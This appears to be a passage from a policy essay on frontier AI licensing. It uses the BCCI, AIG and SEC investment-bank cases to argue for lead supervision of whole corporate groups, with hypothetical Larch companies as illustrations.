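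After Teterboro, the FAA clarified and tightened its requirements on operational control, so a charter company cannot hand over responsibility for flights made under its certificate. The nuclear rule on transfers can also apply when a plant's owner hires an outside company to help operate or maintain it. The NRC's *Criteria for Triggering a Review under 10 CFR 50.80* (2001) addresses these arrangements, some of which amount to transfers that need consent. In its *Staff Requirements*, the commission told its staff to include authority over a site's security programs among the factors they consider.

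Most of a frontier developer's contractors do not take over its decisions. To identify those that do, the regulator should look at who can start and stop a run, who controls access to the weights, and who decides that a model has passed its tests. Larch Research could pay Tarn's technicians to keep the servers running without the regulator's consent. If Larch let Rowan's engineers make those three decisions, it would need consent, and Rowan AI would need a license.

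## The record of group supervision in finance

In the 1960s the Bank Holding Company Act covered only companies that controlled two or more banks, so a company could avoid the Federal Reserve's supervision by owning only one. The Fed's chairman had warned Congress in 1955 that the same abuses could arise in a group with one bank as in a group with several. According to a congressional count cited in *Historical Review of "Umbrella Supervision" by the Board of Governors* (Greenlee 2008), 106 registered holding companies held $48.9 billion in bank deposits in June 1968. That December, 783 existing or proposed one-bank holding companies, all outside the act, held about $108 billion. Congress extended the act to them at the end of 1970.

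The statute was at fault there, because examiners cannot inspect a company the law does not cover. Three later failures are harder to diagnose, because regulators were overseeing at least part of each group.

### BCCI

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands, and neither did much business in its home country. A Treasury minister told the House of Commons that the Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries, the Cayman bank had 63 in 28, and other companies in the group ran 255 more offices (Hansard, 1992). Abedi and his senior staff managed the group from London.

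*The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 Senate report by John Kerry and Hank Brown, explains why each authority left supervision of BCCI to others. Luxembourg did not supervise the whole group because BCCI did its banking elsewhere. The Cayman Islands attracted banks by regulating them very little. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank. Two auditors divided the accounts between them, so no auditor saw the whole group either.

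The company boundaries that confused outsiders mattered much less to BCCI's own staff. According to *BCCI's Criminality*, another chapter of the Senate report, the bank's liquidators found that it had in several respects operated as a single entity, without clearly identifying which company was responsible for a transaction.

In the spring of 1990 Price Waterhouse, which by then audited the entire BCCI group, told the Bank of England about heavy loan losses and evidence of fraud. The Bank tried to keep BCCI open with money from its majority shareholders in Abu Dhabi. It also let BCCI move its headquarters, officers and records there, and investigators later struggled to get access to them. Regulators finally closed BCCI in July 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that losses to depositors and creditors would probably exceed $10 billion.

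BCCI had no lead supervisor, but in Britain the main fault was weak use of adequate powers. Lord Justice Bingham, the judge who led the British inquiry, was not persuaded that the Bank of England had lacked the powers to deal with BCCI. If a group's structure kept the Bank from seeing how it did business, he wrote, the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence". The government's summary of his report, also in Hansard (1992), says that the Bank was slow to impose a suitable regime and relied on Luxembourg for too long. According to The Independent, Bingham thought officials had concentrated too much on what the law did not let them do.

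John Heimann, New York State's chief bank regulator, had taken a firmer line with BCCI in the mid-1970s. A young man with little money of his own applied to buy a New York bank with BCCI's backing. Heimann found that BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no consolidated accounts, and he was able to stop the application without any authority over Luxembourg or London.

BCCI then entered the United States through front men. In 1981 the Fed let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a Washington-area banking company, later renamed First American, after they and their lawyers falsely assured it that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase. The Fed had full authority over the bank's parent but had approved the wrong people as its owners. Other agencies held information that never reached the Fed, and the Fed did not properly follow up a 1989 tip from tax investigators.

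The Fed had also allowed BCCI to advise the investors and pass information to them, which gave BCCI a cover for running the company. The Fed's current rules on control still treat a right to be consulted as harmless, and at least one cloud company has such a right with an AI developer. Unlike BCCI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have disclosed their investments, but a licensing authority should still be able to read what such an adviser has written to the developer, as well as the contract that limits the adviser's role.

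### The reforms after BCCI

Under the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991, a foreign bank can enter the United States only if an authority in its home country supervises the whole group and the bank agrees to give American regulators the information they want. The Fed can examine any of the bank's US offices, and regulators can shut down its American business if the bank breaks the law or takes unsafe risks.

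An international committee of bank supervisors agreed on similar rules the next year. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) contains four:

- A home authority capable of consolidated supervision should oversee every international banking group, and should be able to prevent structures that obstruct it.
- A bank should have the consent of both its home authority and the host country before it opens an office abroad.
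- Home authorities should be able to collect information from their banks' foreign offices.
- A host country that finds any of these conditions missing may restrict the bank or keep it out.

Kerry and Brown thought the American law left gaps. A bank based entirely in a country with lax supervision could still qualify, and foreign secrecy laws could still block access to evidence. The international rules also proved hard to apply, and the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) made 29 recommendations to address the problems. The committee has since replaced the 1992 standards, but its current principles, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 12* (2024), still require supervision of the whole group.

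The last of the 1992 standards lets a host country admit a bank that isn't properly supervised at home if the host agrees to supervise the local offices itself, as though they were a separate bank. If Britain licensed frontier AI under the same rule, it would have to refuse DeepMind Technologies a license or supervise it as a separate company, because no American authority supervises Alphabet as a group. Supervising only DeepMind Technologies would achieve little, because most of what the British regulator would want to control happens in Alphabet's other companies.

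### AIG

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers, with $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. The U.S. Treasury counted regulators in 20 states and more than 130 foreign governments that oversaw parts of its insurance business. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a small federal agency for savings banks, supervised the whole group. It became the supervisor of AIG's parent because it had given AIG a savings bank charter in 1999. That savings bank had only $1.1 billion in assets as late as 2010, about a thousandth of the group's total in 2007.

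The worst losses came from a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which it promised to pay if certain loans or securities defaulted. Dinallo (2009), in *New York Insurance Chief Dinallo’s U.S. Senate Testimony on AIG*, noted that the unit had no insurance license and that no state regulated it. It could sell so many swaps because the AIG parent company guaranteed all of its obligations, which let it rely on the parent's top credit rating. By December 2005, when the unit decided to stop writing this kind of contract, it had $80 billion of them. As the mortgage market collapsed, its customers demanded cash as security.

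AIG's licensed insurers lost money too. They lent out securities for cash that they had to return on short notice, and invested much of it in long-term mortgage securities. In the Senate Banking Committee's *American International Group* (2009), Senator Richard Shelby put these losses at about $21 billion in 2008. In September 2008 the Fed lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80% in the company.

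At a hearing the following March, a Fed official blamed the fact that no one was in charge of the whole group, according to LAist. Scott Polakoff, the acting director of the OTS, then said that his agency bore some responsibility and had not fully assessed the risk in AIG's complex products, as Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight* recounts.

In *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), Finn, a regional director at the OTS, gave a fuller defense. He argued that Congress had written the law to protect savings banks from their parents, that Financial Products never did business with AIG's savings bank, and that protecting the wider economy was not the agency's job. The OTS did examine the group every year and from 2006 brought AIG's other regulators together annually. In March 2008, more than two years after Financial Products had stopped writing the contracts, the agency downgraded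 the group's rating and told AIG that its oversight of the unit lacked "independence, transparency, and granularity," according to Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk* (2008).

The law had put the right company, AIG's parent, under supervision, but the OTS was badly suited to the task. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, said a group of that size had needed a larger and better-funded regulator, according to Emptywheel's *Joe Baca* (2009). The OTS also made weak use of the powers it had. Congress had limited what it could demand from subsidiaries with their own regulators, but that limit didn't cover Financial Products, which had none. Shelby questioned, though, whether the agency's authority reached the unit's offices in London and Hong Kong.

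Finn's defense shows why an AI statute should direct the regulator to protect the public from dangerous models anywhere in the licensee's corporate group. Suppose Larch Tuning, a sister company of the licensed laboratory, Larch Research, adapts a rival's published model into a tool for breaking into computers. Larch Research loses no money and no weights, so a regulator charged only with protecting the licensee could say, as the OTS did, that the sister company was somebody else's responsibility.

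Dinallo complained that AIG had been able to choose its supervisor by buying a savings and loan. More generally, Perkins (2020) describes in *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* how banks may look for the most lenient agency, and how agencies funded by fees may become lenient to attract them. If states issued frontier licenses and the licensing state also supervised the parent, a group could put a small laboratory in the most lenient state. Congress could prevent this by naming one lead supervisor for every frontier group and paying for it out of general funds.

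### The SEC's voluntary program

In 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, pointed out that no American law required the parents of the big investment banks to keep enough capital or cash for the group as a whole. The SEC supervised the banks' brokerage companies. In 2004 it offered to supervise the parents as well, and the five largest groups joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They had reason to volunteer because joining spared their European businesses from EU supervision, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority*.

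In 2008 the SEC's CSE program lost its members. JPMorgan Chase rescued Bear Stearns in March. In September Lehman went bankrupt, Merrill agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Fed. Cox ended the program on September 26. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work." The banks could leave at any time, and the SEC had no specific legal authority over their parent companies.

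The same day, the SEC's inspector general published a report criticizing the agency's oversight of Bear Stearns, according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. Staff had noticed warning signs, such as the bank's heavy concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made it cut back. Cox's explanation suited an agency that wanted more power from Congress and less blame. The two accounts are compatible, though, because an examiner who knows that a bank can leave the program has a reason not to push hard.

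The White House accord is also voluntary and has the same weakness. The investment banks at least risked trouble with the EU if they left. AI companies may stay in the accord to persuade Congress that it need not legislate, but they would lose that motive if a bill passed or failed.

### The case against group regulation

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, questioned group supervision itself in *A Critical Take on Group Regulation of Insurers in the United States* (2015). American states license each insurance company separately and require it to hold enough money to pay its own policyholders. Schwarcz warned that a group supervisor could weaken the regulators of the individual companies, create false confidence, and lead investors to assume that the government would back the group.

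BCCI and AIG give some support to the first two warnings. In BCCI's case, the Bank of England relied on regulators in Luxembourg. In AIG's, the OTS relied on state insurance departments for information about the insurers, and nobody stopped the insurers' risky use of borrowed cash. An AI regulator in charge of a whole group might similarly assume that the laboratory's own examiners had checked the weights, while those examiners assumed that someone else had inspected the group's security team.

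The worry about implied backing fits AIG less well. The government rescued the company because so many banks and customers depended on it, and the OTS's name probably hadn't reassured many investors. The risk could take another form in AI, where a developer might advertise its parent's federal approval as proof that its model was safe.

Supporters of group supervision, including the Federal Reserve, reply that some risks do not belong to any single company. In AIG's case, the parent gave the guarantee, Financial Products used it, and the insurers' reputation for strength made it valuable, but no state insurance regulator had power over the parent's decision. Yoo (2013), in *Financial Regulation and Supervision Across Business Lines in the United States*, describes two main dangers in such groups: contagion, in which trouble spreads between affiliates, and arbitrage, in which a group puts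 an activity wherever regulation is weakest.

State insurance regulators prefer an approach they call "windows and walls." They require reports about the parent and its other companies (the windows) and restrict payments out of the insurer (the walls), but leave the parent's own business mostly alone. For AI, the walls would go around the weights and the laboratory's safety budget. This would meet Schwarcz's first objection better than full group supervision, because the laboratory's regulator would stay in charge. But the regulator could not give the parent orders, and it would need that power if the board of Larch Holdings insisted on an early training run.

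### What researchers have measured

Case histories of failures cannot show how many failures group supervision prevented. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for an effect of supervision in ordinary years. The Fed's examiners spend more time on the largest few bank holding companies in each of its 12 districts, so a company among the largest in one district gets more attention than one of the same size that ranks much lower in another. The economists matched and compared such companies. Those that received more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, and grew and earned about as much as the others.

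That is good evidence that more hours of examination help, but it does not show what happens when a parent has no supervisor, because every company in the comparison had one.

Adam Ashcraft, also at the New York Fed, found in *Are Bank Holding Companies a Source of Strength to Their Banking Subsidiaries?* (2008) that banks whose parent owned several banks were less likely to get into trouble than banks that stood alone or were their parent's only bank. When they did get into trouble, they were more likely to receive new capital and survive. The advantage appeared only after a 1989 law let the government charge a failed bank's losses to its sister banks, so legal responsibility within the group seems to have mattered more than simply belonging to a group. For AI, this supports making Larch Models or Larch Holdings pay when Larch Research cannot.

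Some banks have concluded that a supervised parent is not worth having. In 2018 Zions, a regional bank based in Utah, merged its holding company into the bank, which held nearly all the group's assets. This ended the Fed's supervision of the parent and left the bank's own regulator in charge. Anthropic's structure resembles that of Zions after the merger, because its top company does the training itself. A second layer of supervision would mostly examine the same people again.

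### How much carries over to AI

Arbitrage is the danger that carries over most directly from finance. A group can put its riskiest work in an unlicensed company, as AIG did with its derivatives, and an AI developer could do much the same by dividing its laboratory among several subsidiaries. Contagion carries over less well. AIG's Financial Products unit brought down the rest of the group because customers and lenders could all demand their money at once, and losses at one company used up cash that the others needed. By contrast, Waymo's cars would keep running if a dangerous model escaped from DeepMind. Trouble can still spread through a shared network or a cut in the parent's budget, but a regulator can list and inspect these specific channels.

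Money and model weights both move easily between affiliates, but only money can be restored afterward. The Fed's loan to AIG replaced cash that the company no longer had. A court can order an affiliate to return a payment, and a parent can add capital to a weak bank. These remedies don't work for a copied model, because the person who returns a copy may have kept another. They also can't recover what engineers know when they change employers.

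A financial supervisor that finds a problem late can still limit the damage, but an AI supervisor often could not, because a large model can be copied out of a building in minutes. An annual examination of the group, like the one the Office of Thrift Supervision conducted at AIG, would be useful for checking budgets and the quality of the security team. For protecting the weights, the better precedent is the Basel Committee's requirement that two authorities consent before a bank opens an office abroad. A developer would likewise need consent from its home regulator and the host country before it sent a copy of a frontier model to a foreign affiliate.

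Finance also has measures that AI lacks. The most important is capital, which is what a company owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before creditors lose anything, and regulators can set a minimum and act when a bank falls below it. It was one of four parts of the OTS's rating for a whole group, and the table applies each part to the Larch companies.

| Part of the rating | What OTS examiners assessed | What it would reveal at Larch |
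|---|---|---|
| Capital | Whether the group could absorb unexpected losses | Whether the parent could pay fines and the cost of a safe shutdown |
| Organizational structure | Ownership, concentrations of risk and dealings between affiliates | Which companies hold copies of the weights |
| Risk management | Whether the board and executives could identify and control risks | Whether the board waits for outside testers |
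| Earnings and liquidity | Profits and available cash | Whether the laboratory could keep its security staff if Tarn Cloud called in its loans |

An AI regulator could use the organizational and management questions almost unchanged. The financial questions would measure the group's ability to pay, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its next model is, since a well-funded developer can still run a careless laboratory. Test results and security ratings are the closest substitutes for a capital ratio, but no one knows what test score makes a model safe enough, and no financial reserve can make up for the theft of a model's weights.

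Financial numbers can mislead too, so the difference should not be overstated. The SEC's inspector general found that Bear Stearns met the capital and liquidity requirements of the SEC's supervision program when it collapsed. AIG's swaps covered the layer of the securities that was widely considered the safest.

Bank supervisors also have far more companies to learn from than a frontier AI regulator would. Perkins counted just over 5,000 American banks in October 2020, enough for a study like Hirtle's to compare similar ones. A frontier AI regulator might have ten licensees. That would let it station examiners permanently at each one and learn each group's structure in detail, which the OTS could not do at AIG. But there would probably be too few serious accidents to show which inspections worked, so the regulator would need reports of near misses from the whole group, including sister companies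 that hold no license.
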